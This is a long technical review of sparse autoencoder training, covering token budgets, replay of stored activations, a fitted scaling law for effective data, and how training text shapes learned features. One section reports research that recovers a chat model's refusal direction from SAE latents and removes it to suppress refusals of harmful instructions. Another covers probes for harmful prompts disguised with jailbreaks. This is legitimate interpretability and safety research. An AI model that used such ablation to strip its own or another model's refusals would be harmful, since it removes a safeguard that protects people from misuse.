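| 0.040 | 163 | 158 | 564 |
| 0.030 | 271 | 270 | 914 |

If the warm-up had not finished, the L0 values at 5 million tokens should be close to those in the last column. They are instead almost identical to those of the full runs, so the penalty must have reached full strength. Either the trainers shortened the warm-up for small budgets or the runs went over the same activations several times, but only the training code could show which.

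If the runs made a single pass, the results measure the combined effect of less data and fewer updates. Extra passes over the same activations might then recover some of the missing features. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* reports that extra passes can work nearly as well as new activations once the stored set is varied enough. A single pass could also partly explain why only 2.2% of BatchTopK latents matched the reference. If Ghosh and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' cutoff, which counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, the auxiliary loss could never have revived one in a run of 5 million tokens.

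If the number of steps really was constant, the 5-million-token SAEs went over their data about 100 times, and the low match rates would be the result of too little variety in the data. The compute savings would also be smaller, because using fewer tokens would reduce the compute needed to run the language model but not to train the SAE.

### Did the runs start from the same weights?

In the three example pairs, latent 2782 is matched with latent 2782, 411 with 2629, and 1507 with 1507. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so two runs with independent starting weights should almost never give matched latents the same index. With 16,384 latents, the chance for any one pair is about 1 in 16,384. Finding two pairs out of three with the same index is near-conclusive evidence that the runs shared their initial weights.

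Starting SAEs from the same initial weights is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of data, since it removes one source of random variation. It also makes the match rates higher than they would be for independently trained SAEs, because latents that start in the same place are more likely to end in the same place.

Traces of the starting weights may also explain the early agreement between encoder and decoder matchings. The SAEBench recipe uses matched initialisation, so if a latent keeps some of its starting direction in both runs, both matchings can pair it with its counterpart even when the two have learned different things. The first example looks like such a case, because its two latents have the same number but a similarity below 0.2 and unrelated descriptions. The 67% agreement at 5 million tokens could therefore partly measure how much of the starting weights remains.

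Latents that are dead in both runs are an extreme version of this. If neither run ever moves them, they keep identical directions and count as shared. The published tables don't give the number of dead latents, but the ReLU results are consistent with this problem. In the 5-million-token ReLU SAE for Qwen3-8B, 33% of latents counted as shared at a threshold of 0.3 and 19% at 0.7. For BatchTopK, the figure fell from 34% to 1%. The ReLU SAE evidently had a group of latents with almost the same directions as in the reference. These could be easy features that any SAE learns quickly, or latents that training never changed. Until someone repeats the comparison without the dead latents, the higher match rates of ReLU SAEs are no reason to think they need less data.

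### What would a perfect score be?

Ghosh and colleagues don't report the match rate between two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens, or any repeated runs with different seeds. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from training on fewer tokens.

The published figures allow two readings of the 29% overlap between a 50-million-token SAE and the reference, depending on how many latents two full runs with different seeds share. If two full runs share 35% of their latents, the 50-million-token SAE is almost as close to the reference as another full run would be, and the extra 450 million tokens did little for reproducibility. If two full runs share 90%, the 29% overlap means that most of the latents need more training.

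The runs probably shared their starting weights, so a fair baseline would use those same weights and change only the order or selection of the data. A second baseline with new starting weights would show how many latents someone else could expect to reproduce. The existing figures do show that more tokens brought the latents closer to the reference in all six combinations of language model and SAE type, even where the benchmark scores had stopped changing.

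### Picking a budget

The evidence supports roughly these starting points for a 16k SAE on a model about the size of Gemma 2 2B. They are judgements that nobody has tested as rules.

| Purpose | Tokens | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs and bad settings | 5 to 25 million | Warm-ups must fit within the run |
| Comparing SAE types by reconstruction | 50 million | Close results need a longer run |
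| Reporting SAEBench scores | 500 million | Matches the public SAEs |
| Making claims about individual latents | 500 million or more | Check that another run finds the same latents |

Comparing SAE types after short training runs can favour the type that learns fastest over the one that ends up best, so a researcher who has narrowed the choice to two types should train both for longer. The public results browser from Karvonen and colleagues lets users compare SAEs by training time and see how much a score depends on it without training their own.

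For individual latents, training a second SAE with a different seed matters more than reaching any particular number of tokens. Someone who wants to write about a deception latent, for example, should first check that the second SAE has it too. *Position* (2025) argues that reporting this kind of consistency should be standard practice, and adds that more consistent features tend to get more similar explanations.

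Wider SAEs need more training tokens. Gao and colleagues' estimate of how convergence scales with width implies that a budget of 50 million tokens for an SAE with 16k latents corresponds to roughly 120 million tokens for one with 65k.

A larger token budget costs little at this scale. According to an informal estimate from the online discussion of SAEBench's release, training six 16k SAEs of different sparsities on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations costs about one dollar, including running the language model. At that rate, 500 million tokens would cost about $2.50 for all six, and cutting from 500 million to 50 million would save a little over two dollars.

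Evaluating SAEs can take more time than training them on fewer tokens saves. The timings that Karvonen and colleagues list for an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, add up to 110 minutes per 16k SAE for the full benchmark, plus about two and a half hours of setup. Six SAEs would take more than 13 hours, including setup. Small token budgets are more useful to someone who trains wide SAEs on many layers of a large model, but Ghosh and colleagues tested no width above 65k and no language model above 8 billion parameters.

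## Repeating stored activations instead of generating new ones

Let $N$ be an SAE's token budget and $U$ its number of unique activations, so it makes $N/U$ passes over its data. It is unclear whether Ghosh and colleagues reduced only $U$ in their short runs or $N$ as well. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov varied $U$ while holding $N$ constant. They found that an SAE can reuse a fairly small stored set many times and still reconstruct almost as well as one that never sees an activation twice.

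### Why the size of the stored set matters

Activations take up far more space than text. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KiB at two bytes per number, while the token it came from takes two bytes. Storing 1.28 billion activations without repeats takes 9.54 TiB.

*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the same model, stored no activations in advance. It used a refilled buffer like SAEBench's, which shuffles activations but does not repeat them. Google DeepMind stored activations, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) estimates that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

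Large stored sets of activations can also be slow to shuffle. According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the company had 100 TB of activations by the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, and shuffling them took days until its engineers rewrote the procedure. Some large SAEs are still trained for only one epoch, including one with 2.1 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

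### Features that a small set misses

An SAE cannot learn a feature that never occurs in its training data, however often it goes through that data. If a feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the activations are independent samples, the probability that a set of $U$ activations misses it is

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}.$$

The table shows this calculation for a feature present on one token in 10 million. The last column assumes that the feature lasts 20 tokens each time it appears and the trainer stores whole passages.

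| Unique activations | Expected occurrences | Chance of missing it, independent tokens | Chance of missing it, runs of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.5 | 61% | 98% |
| 40 million | 4 | 2% | 82% |
| 1.28 billion | 128 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

Runs make such a difference because they bunch the feature's occurrences into fewer places without changing its frequency, so 40 million activations contain only 0.2 runs on average.

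Real activations are correlated in this way, though not equally for all features. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a language model's activations remain as the distance between positions grows. Both the similarity and the SAE features lasted over longer distances in deeper layers, and removing the long-lasting features reduced the similarity. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that most features are short-lived and a few are long-lasting. The simple formula is therefore most misleading for long-lasting features, such as those that represent the topic of a passage. A trainer can reduce the problem by keeping a few activations from each of many passages, but must then run the language model on more text.

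An SAE also needs more than one example of a rare feature to learn it, because a single example isn't enough to separate the feature from everything else in the same activation.

### Ninety-six runs with a fixed token budget

Koriagin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, using FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They combined four widths with token budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion. For each combination they tried eight values of $U$, from the whole budget (one pass) down to 1/128 of it (128 passes). The batch size was always 4,096, so SAEs with the same token budget trained for the same number of steps.

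They measured EV on a million tokens that no SAE had trained on. Each cell below gives the best EV for that width and budget, followed by the smallest stored set that gave an EV within 0.005 of the best.

| Width | 128M tokens | 640M tokens | 1.28B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639, 8M | 0.652, 20M | 0.653, 20M |
| 32k | 0.661, 16M | 0.680, 40M | 0.681, 40M |
| 64k | 0.665, 16M | 0.700, 80M | 0.703, 80M |
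| 128k | 0.673, 16M | 0.711, 80M | 0.720, 160M |

At the largest budget, the sufficient set doubles in size each time the SAE's width doubles, staying at about 1,200 unique activations per latent. For the three narrower SAEs, the set is no larger at 1.28 billion tokens than at 640 million. Once the set is varied enough, a longer run can make more passes over it.

The doubling is only approximate, because the sizes tested also increased by factors of two. With 16k latents, 10 million activations were too few and 20 million were enough, so the threshold is between those two numbers. (The paper gives an interval of 20 to 40 million, but 20 million were already enough.) From 16k to 128k latents, the number of activations needed could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 4 to 16.

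Repeating a very small set of activations noticeably lowered EV, and extra width barely helped with so little variety in the data. At the 128-million-token budget, SAEs that made 128 passes over 1 million activations reached an EV of 0.580 with 16k latents, 0.587 with 32k and 0.586 with 64k.

At the smallest budget, the 128k SAE was badly undertrained and reached only 0.673 at its best, so more variety could not help it much. Its figure of 16 million therefore does not mean that 16 million activations are enough for an SAE of that width.

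Features missing from the stored set cannot explain why thresholds are this high. In a set of 20 million activations, the average latent of the 16k SAE is active on about 39,000. A shortage of different examples for the rarer latents more likely limits these SAEs.

### Two ways to value a repeat

Repeated activations can replace new ones or extend a run that would otherwise have stopped. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) separate these two cases for language-model training and argue that confusing them has made earlier studies seem to disagree.

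The plateau in the table concerns how well repeated activations replace new ones, but the table also shows the value of training longer. An SAE with 16k latents reached an EV of at least 0.648 after 64 passes over 20 million activations, while one that made a single pass over 128 million reached 0.639. The first SAE used less than a sixth as many unique activations but trained for ten times as many steps.

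The ICML abstract of *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* makes the stronger claim that quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations. This is not true of SAEs trained too briefly. With 128k latents, one pass over 128 million activations gave an EV of 0.673, and eight passes over 160 million activations gave at least 0.714. Most of that gain must come from the extra passes.

### A formula for effective activations

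To predict EV from $U$ and $N$, Koriagin and colleagues borrow a formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. It converts a set of repeated examples into the number of new ones that would be equally useful. With $R = N/U - 1$ for the number of repeats after the first pass,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right].$$

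In the formula, the value of a repeat decays as $e^{-r/R^{*}}$, where $r$ is the number of repeats so far. Adding up these values from 0 to $R$ gives $R^{*}(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}})$. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^{*}$, repeats are nearly as good as new activations. When $R$ is much larger, further passes add almost nothing, and the effective number of activations approaches $U(1 + R^{*})$. Muennighoff and colleagues found an $R^{*}$ of about 15 for language models, and training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on new data.

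For an SAE with width $m$, the fitted law is

$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,m^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^{*} = 103.3\,m^{-0.526}.$$

The constant 0.760 is the extrapolated EV ceiling for this layer at $k = 32$; the best observed EV was 0.720. The next term is the loss from limited width, and the last is the loss from limited data. Because $R^{*}$ falls with width, from about 24 at 16k to 8 at 128k, repeats lose their value sooner in wider SAEs. A fit with one $R^{*}$ for all widths gave 13.7, but AIC, which penalises extra parameters, strongly favoured the version above, in which $R^{*}$ varies with width.

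The paper does not give the units of $m$ and $N_{\text{eff}}$. They appear to be thousands of latents and millions of activations, because the parameters reproduce the data in those units. With raw counts, the parameters would give an EV of about 0.76 for every SAE in the grid.

Take 32k latents, a token budget of 1.28 billion and a stored set of 40 million:

1. The number of repeats is $R = 1280/40 - 1 = 31$.
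2. The repetition scale is $R^{*} = 103.3 \times 32^{-0.526} \approx 16.7$.
3. The effective number is $40\,[1 + 16.7\,(1 - e^{-31/16.7})] \approx 603$ million.
4. Limited width costs $0.328 \times 32^{-0.486} \approx 0.061$, and limited data costs $0.440 \times 603^{-0.477} \approx 0.021$.
5. The predicted EV is $0.760 - 0.061 - 0.021 \approx 0.678$, close to the observed plateau of 0.681.

Other set sizes give the following predictions for the same width and budget:

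| Unique activations | Passes | Effective activations | Predicted EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 128 | 177M | 0.662 |
| 20M | 64 | 346M | 0.672 |
| 40M | 32 | 603M | 0.678 |
| 80M | 16 | 872M | 0.682 |
| 1,280M | 1 | 1,280M | 0.685 |

With the 40-million set, a repeated activation is worth on average only about 45% of a new one. Replay still works well here because even new activations now add very little. Doubling the effective number of activations from 600 million to 1.2 billion would raise EV by only about 0.006.

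The same flatness makes the effective number very uncertain. Chai and Xiong warn that small errors in a fitted law cause large errors in effective data wherever the curve is flat. The SAE law's typical error of 0.0048 in EV would move the effective number in the example from 603 million to anywhere between about 390 million and 1.04 billion.

Chai and Xiong also found that formulas of this type cannot represent runs in which repetition does harm. About a quarter of the repeated language-model runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. Koriagin and colleagues' grid cannot show whether heavy replay harms an SAE in this way, because the only repeated runs with a single-pass counterpart on equally many activations are those with two passes over 640 million.

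The order of repeats also mattered in language models. Training on one part of the data several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the same repeats over the whole run. Nobody appears to have tested this for SAEs, but going through the whole stored set before repeating any of it seems safer.

### How far the result carries over

Koriagin and colleagues also ran the experiment with other SAE types and other text, always using 32k latents and 640 million tokens. For mathematics and Python code, they measured the 0.005 tolerance relative to the run without repeats.

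| Change | Reference EV | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK on web text (main setting) | 0.680 | 40M |
| TopK | 0.681 | 40M |
| JumpReLU, L0 about 100 | 0.763 | 40M |
| Mathematical text | 0.667 | 80M |
| Python code | 0.716 | 40M |

JumpReLU's higher EV can't be used to judge its quality relative to the other types, because its L0 was about three times as high. The set size found for mathematics is only the next size up among those tested, and the 40-million set narrowly missed the tolerance, with an EV 0.0065 below the reference.

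EV also levelled off in layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and in the middle layers of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The plateaus ranged from 0.681 to 0.796, so the constants in the law do not carry over to other models and layers. Keeping the shape of the curve and refitting only its level and scale gave a typical error below 0.001. This is a fairly easy test, since each curve has only eight points and all the SAEs had the same width.

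Within the main grid, a law fitted to the smallest and largest token budgets predicted EV at 640 million tokens with a typical error of 0.0031. A law fitted to the three narrower SAEs predicted the 128k SAE well at 1.28 billion tokens but less well at smaller budgets, where that SAE was undertrained. The law is therefore least reliable for wide SAEs trained on few tokens.

The formula tends to give a set size that is large enough, and sometimes larger than necessary. Its result matched the measurements in six of the 12 combinations of width and budget and was twice as large in the other six. In the worked example, the predicted EV for 40 million activations is 0.006 below that for a run without repeats, so someone using the formula would store 80 million, although 40 million proved to be enough.

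### What replay saves

Across the grid, the smallest sufficient sets are 8 to 64 times smaller than the full budget. The savings in computation are smaller, because the SAE still trains on all $N$ activations and only the language model runs less. If $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating an activation and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ the cost of training on it once, a run without repeats costs

$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

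times as much as a run with replay. Running the first half of Llama-3.1 8B takes very roughly 7 billion operations per token, and training takes about $12dm$, or 0.8 billion at 16k and 6.4 billion at 128k. For a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, this gives:

| Width | Passes | Storage without repeats | Storage with replay | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 64 | 9.54 TiB | 153 GiB | 8.5 times |
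| 32k | 32 | 9.54 TiB | 305 GiB | 4.7 times |
| 64k | 16 | 9.54 TiB | 610 GiB | 2.8 times |
| 128k | 8 | 9.54 TiB | 1.19 TiB | 1.8 times |

These figures are theoretical because Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times. The savings also shrink if several SAEs train on the same stored activations, because those SAEs already share the compute used to generate them. A shared set has to be large enough for the widest SAE.

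### What the EV plateau can hide

The recommended set depends on how much EV the trainer is willing to lose. A loss of 0.005 is between a fifth and a third of the EV an SAE gains from doubling its width at 1.28 billion tokens. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubles the number of unique activations that three of the four widths need at the 640-million-token budget, and the storage savings fall from 8–32 times to 4–16 times.

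Each point in the grid also comes from a single training run, so there are no error bars. If EV varies between runs by even a few thousandths, chance could move some of the thresholds by one grid step. All the BatchTopK and TopK SAEs used $k = 32$, far below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for two smaller models. Nobody knows whether SAEs with a higher L0 need more variety or less.

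Other measures do not always level off at the same point as EV. Koriagin and colleagues ran four SAEBench measures on 24 of the SAEs with a 640-million-token budget. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with the number of unique activations. Automated interpretability scores were high throughout, but the 32k and 64k SAEs came close to their best scores only at 160 million unique activations, whereas their EV came close to its best at 40 and 80 million respectively. The differences beyond the EV threshold were small.

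Absorption got worse in the 32k and 64k SAEs as the number of unique activations increased. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same trend with larger token budgets, but here the number of training steps was constant, so longer training cannot be the cause. As with short runs, a low absorption score from a small stored set may only mean that the SAE lacks specific latents.

The most serious gap concerns rare features, because missing them barely changes EV. Suppose a stored set lacks 10,000 features that each appear on one token in 10 million. Together they appear on about one token in 1,000, so losing them all would lower EV by about 0.001 at most, well within the tolerance. Koriagin and colleagues also did not match latents between SAEs trained with different amounts of replay, so we don't know whether replay leads to the same latents as new data. More passes may help, as they did with agreement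 between seeds in Liu's experiments.

Someone looking for rare features should choose the number of unique activations based on how often those features occur, not on where EV plateaus. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least 10 examples of a feature present on one token in 10 million, a trainer needs about 157 million independent activations. If the feature occurs in runs of 20 tokens, the same chance of seeing at least 10 separate runs requires about 3 billion activations.

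## How the choice of training text matters

How often a feature appears during SAE training depends on both the choice and the amount of text. Most researchers train on general web text, which covers many subjects but contains little text about any one of them. The resulting SAE can score well on average and still lack a usable latent for a concept that matters in chats or in medicine.

### How text decides which features get latents

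An ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss is an average over token positions, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes when it compares such SAEs with ones that work on longer chunks of text. Common features with a large effect on the activation therefore tend to get latents first, and the choice of training text determines which features are common.

Suppose the text comes from several sources. Source $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of the tokens, and feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_{i,s}$ of that source's tokens. If a latent for the feature removes a squared error of $g_i$ each time the feature is present, it lowers the average loss by

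$$g_i \sum_s w_s\,p_{i,s}.$$

With a limited number of latents, training favours the features for which this number is largest. Take a feature that is present on one medical token in 1,000 and on no other tokens:

| Medical share of the text | How often the medical feature occurs | Frequency of features found only in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | one token in a million | unchanged |
| 10% | one token in 10,000 | about 10% lower |
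| 100% | one token in 1,000 | zero |

As a rough rule, a feature ten times rarer needs an SAE ten times as wide. By that rule, raising the medical share of the training text from 0.1% to 10% helps this feature about as much as making the SAE 100 times wider, while other features become only about a tenth less frequent. Raising the share to 100% gains another factor of ten, but the other features then never appear in the training text.

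### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. This direction is a definite target for SAEs, and Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs recover it in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba.

One experiment compared two ReLU SAEs, one trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chat models. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers formatted each Pile passage as a user's message so that the formatting matched too. They then scored each SAE on both kinds of text.

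| Trained on | Scored on | L0 | EV | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On text unlike its training data, each SAE used more latents and still reconstructed less of the model's activations. The Pile SAE transferred better. It raised the model's loss on chats by 0.11 more than the chat SAE did, while the chat SAE raised the loss on the Pile by 0.34 more than the Pile SAE did. These scores come from only 20 passages per dataset, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

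A gap of six points in EV looks modest, but the difference on refusal was much larger. The refusal direction $r$ is the average activation at the end of a harmful instruction minus the average at the end of a harmless one, here over 64 pairs. Replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstructions gives

$$\hat r = \sum_i \big(\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\,d_i,$$

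where $\bar z_i$ is the average value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels out. The formula shows how much each latent contributes, so Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by contribution, kept the top few and fitted new coefficients to reconstruct $r$ as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

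The chat SAE's top two latents activate at the end of harmful requests, and its third activates at the end of harmless ones. Two of the Pile SAE's top three latents have no clear connection to refusal. One often activates at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other activates on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

In each SAE, the researchers also took the latent closest to the refusal direction and removed that latent's direction from the model's activations at every layer and position. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's latent suppressed refusals better than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. They checked some of the answers by hand but did not measure how much these removals damaged the model's other abilities.

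The Pile SAE's closest latent seems to represent references to harm in general, and it often activates on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a separate latent for them, whereas text about harm is common. The formula for mixed sources predicts this. An SAE trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile SAE on many of the tests, so relevant text made up for having a quarter as many tokens.

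The study's main weakness is that it covers only one SAE per dataset, one small model and one SAE type. It also doesn't test whether a much wider SAE trained on the Pile would find the refusal direction, as the mechanism suggests it might.

### Moving from a base model to a chat model

The SAEs in that experiment were all trained on the same language model, but many public SAEs were trained on a different version of the model from the one people want to study. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat model. *Gemma Scope* consists mostly of SAEs for base models, but includes some for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B as a comparison.

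An SAE for a base model can work almost as well in the chat version on ordinary web text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a Gemma Scope SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 2B by inserting its reconstructions into both versions. Across 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, a difference of under 3%. But OpenWebText contains no chats, so the test measures the effect of changing the model, not the kind of text.

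To separate the effect of the training text from that of the model version, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one with chat data and one with the Pile. They then used all four SAEs to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed it better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of training text mattered more than the model version for this direction.

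That finding covers only one direction, and other pairs of base and chat models can differ more than these two do. Similar reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a latent means the same thing in both versions. For example, a latent that responds to violent stories in the base model could start responding to harmful requests in the chat model while the SAE's error hardly changes. Labels from the base model therefore need to be checked on chats.

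People still often study chat models with SAEs trained only on web text. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), for example, uses SAEs trained on OpenWebText for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. If such an SAE has no latent for a chat behaviour, the training text is one of the first possible causes to check.

### Chat data helped SAE probes only partly

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They reported that the SAEs' training text could explain only part of their disappointing results. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained on pretraining text formatted as user messages, but not on replies written by the model. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on chats and also continued training (finetuned) the existing ones on chats.

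The researchers used the SAEs to build probes that take either the values of a few latents or the SAE's reconstruction as input. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and disguised some of the prompts with jailbreaks. They used another 1,014 prompts of the same kind to check for overfitting. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training examples and harmless prompts that only looked harmful.

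A linear probe on the model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. No single SAE latent matched the probe, even on the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Finetuning the SAE on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

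Some of the information was already missing from the reconstructions. The table shows how much worse a linear probe did on the reconstructions than on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Finetuning reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts by about a fifth. It slightly increased the loss on familiar ones, but those differences are tiny.

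The unfamiliar prompts differ from the probe's training text, but they may not differ from the SAE's. Both kinds of mismatch can hurt, but choosing better text for the SAE can address only the second. Adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning text made no significant difference, and neither did training from scratch instead of finetuning. If a lack of relevant text were the whole problem, at least one of these changes should have helped.

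Smith and colleagues offer other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may learn the right concepts imprecisely. A sparse probe may also pick latents that happen to separate the training examples but mean something else. The researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove some accidental differences between the datasets, such as questions appearing only in the harmless prompts. Removing these differences probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates how useful the SAEs were.

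Choosing better text can give an SAE a better latent for a concept, but someone who already has labelled examples will usually do better with a linear probe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether SAE features for Gemma 2 could identify answerable questions. Probes on the activations outperformed the SAE features within each domain, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other domains. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports no consistent advantage for SAEs, even in difficult conditions.

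### SAEs for a single domain

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue against building one SAE for everything. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with widths from 16,384 to about a million latents, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance and recovered more of the model's loss.

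The researchers matched the SAEs' widths but don't report matching their token budgets. A difference in budget probably doesn't explain the medical SAEs' advantage, since they trained on only 49 million tokens, a tenth of the SAEBench budget. The advantage most likely comes from training on the kind of text used to test them.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the medical content. About 94% of the 195,000 training examples come from MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, and the researchers put all the examples into one format, so an SAE can lower its error by learning what multiple-choice questions look like. A fairer test would use medical text in another form, such as clinical notes, and include a general SAE finetuned on exam questions from other subjects.

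The medical SAEs had latents for specialised ideas, including taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison mostly respond to words such as "often", "get" and "used". Both lists have F1 scores above 0.9, so the Gemma Scope latents were just as easy to describe but less useful to a doctor. However, these are selected examples, and the interpretability test drew on 49 million tokens from a collection of about 50 million, so the medical SAEs had trained on nearly all of its passages.

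To examine what the SAEs missed, O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error on an activation from the activation itself. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably missed features that it could have represented as directions. The medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict, which supports the idea that their latents captured more of the medical features.

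Another of their results is harder to reconcile with that. After they added the linear prediction to the reconstruction, the share of the activation's variance that was still unexplained was higher for the medical SAEs. They take this to mean that only complicated, nonlinear structure is left. It also means that Gemma Scope plus a linear correction explained more of the variance than a medical SAE plus the same kind of correction.

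They don't test the medical SAEs on any other text, so the cost of specialising is unknown. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of that cost. It leaves a general SAE as it is and trains a second one on the first one's errors on text from the new domain, such as chemistry or United Nations debates. The combined reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \text{SAE}_{\text{general}}(x) + \text{SAE}_{\text{domain}}\big(x\big),$$

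where the second SAE learns to predict $x - \text{SAE}_{\text{general}}(x)$. The general latents keep their directions and their labels, and the new ones only have to cover what was missing. The price is a higher L0, because latents from both SAEs can be active on the same token. A fair baseline for this method is therefore a general SAE with as many latents and the same L0 as the two together.

### Text that the model wrote itself

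Specialising assumes that the trainer knows which subject matters. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead try to match the training text to the language model by having the model generate it. They give the model only the token that marks the start of a passage and sample what comes next. They worry that outside text contains material the model never learned to handle, and that SAEs trained on it learn features of the text that the model doesn't really use.

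They trained separate TopK SAEs on such text, the Pile and FineWeb. All SAEs for a given language model had the same width and were trained on the same number of tokens, which was 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B and 100 million for the other models. For each language model and dataset, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and counted how many latents matched one-to-one between the two with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

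| Language model | Pile | Self-generated | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 38.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 18.4% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |

The numbers for self-generated text (middle column) are lower than those for the Pile in every row and lower than those for FineWeb in all but one. They should be the highest if outside text made SAEs less stable. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. The self-generated text may also be too uniform. In Gemma 2B's sample, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token.

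Self-generated text did better than instruction datasets, though not consistently. Instruction datasets are unlike anything in the training data of the two base models used, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched with self-generated text, compared with 13 to 22% with instruction data. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction datasets were within 0.2 percentage points of self-generated text. A model's own text also gave more matches than text from the other Pythia model, although both models had learned from the same corpus. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

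In the paper's most favourable result, training the SAE on self-generated text gave the most accurate probes on reconstructions in 12 of 18 combinations of language model and task, though many of the margins were small. Average accuracy across all 18 was 81.0% for self-generated text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile.

Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that activate on more than 10% of samples of random tokens. Training on self-generated text produced fewer of them in five of seven language models, but they were rare in every case. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made up 0.42% of latents (about 68 of 16,384) with self-generated text and 0.53% (about 88) with the Pile. The count also includes any latent that is active on almost everything, even if it represents something real.

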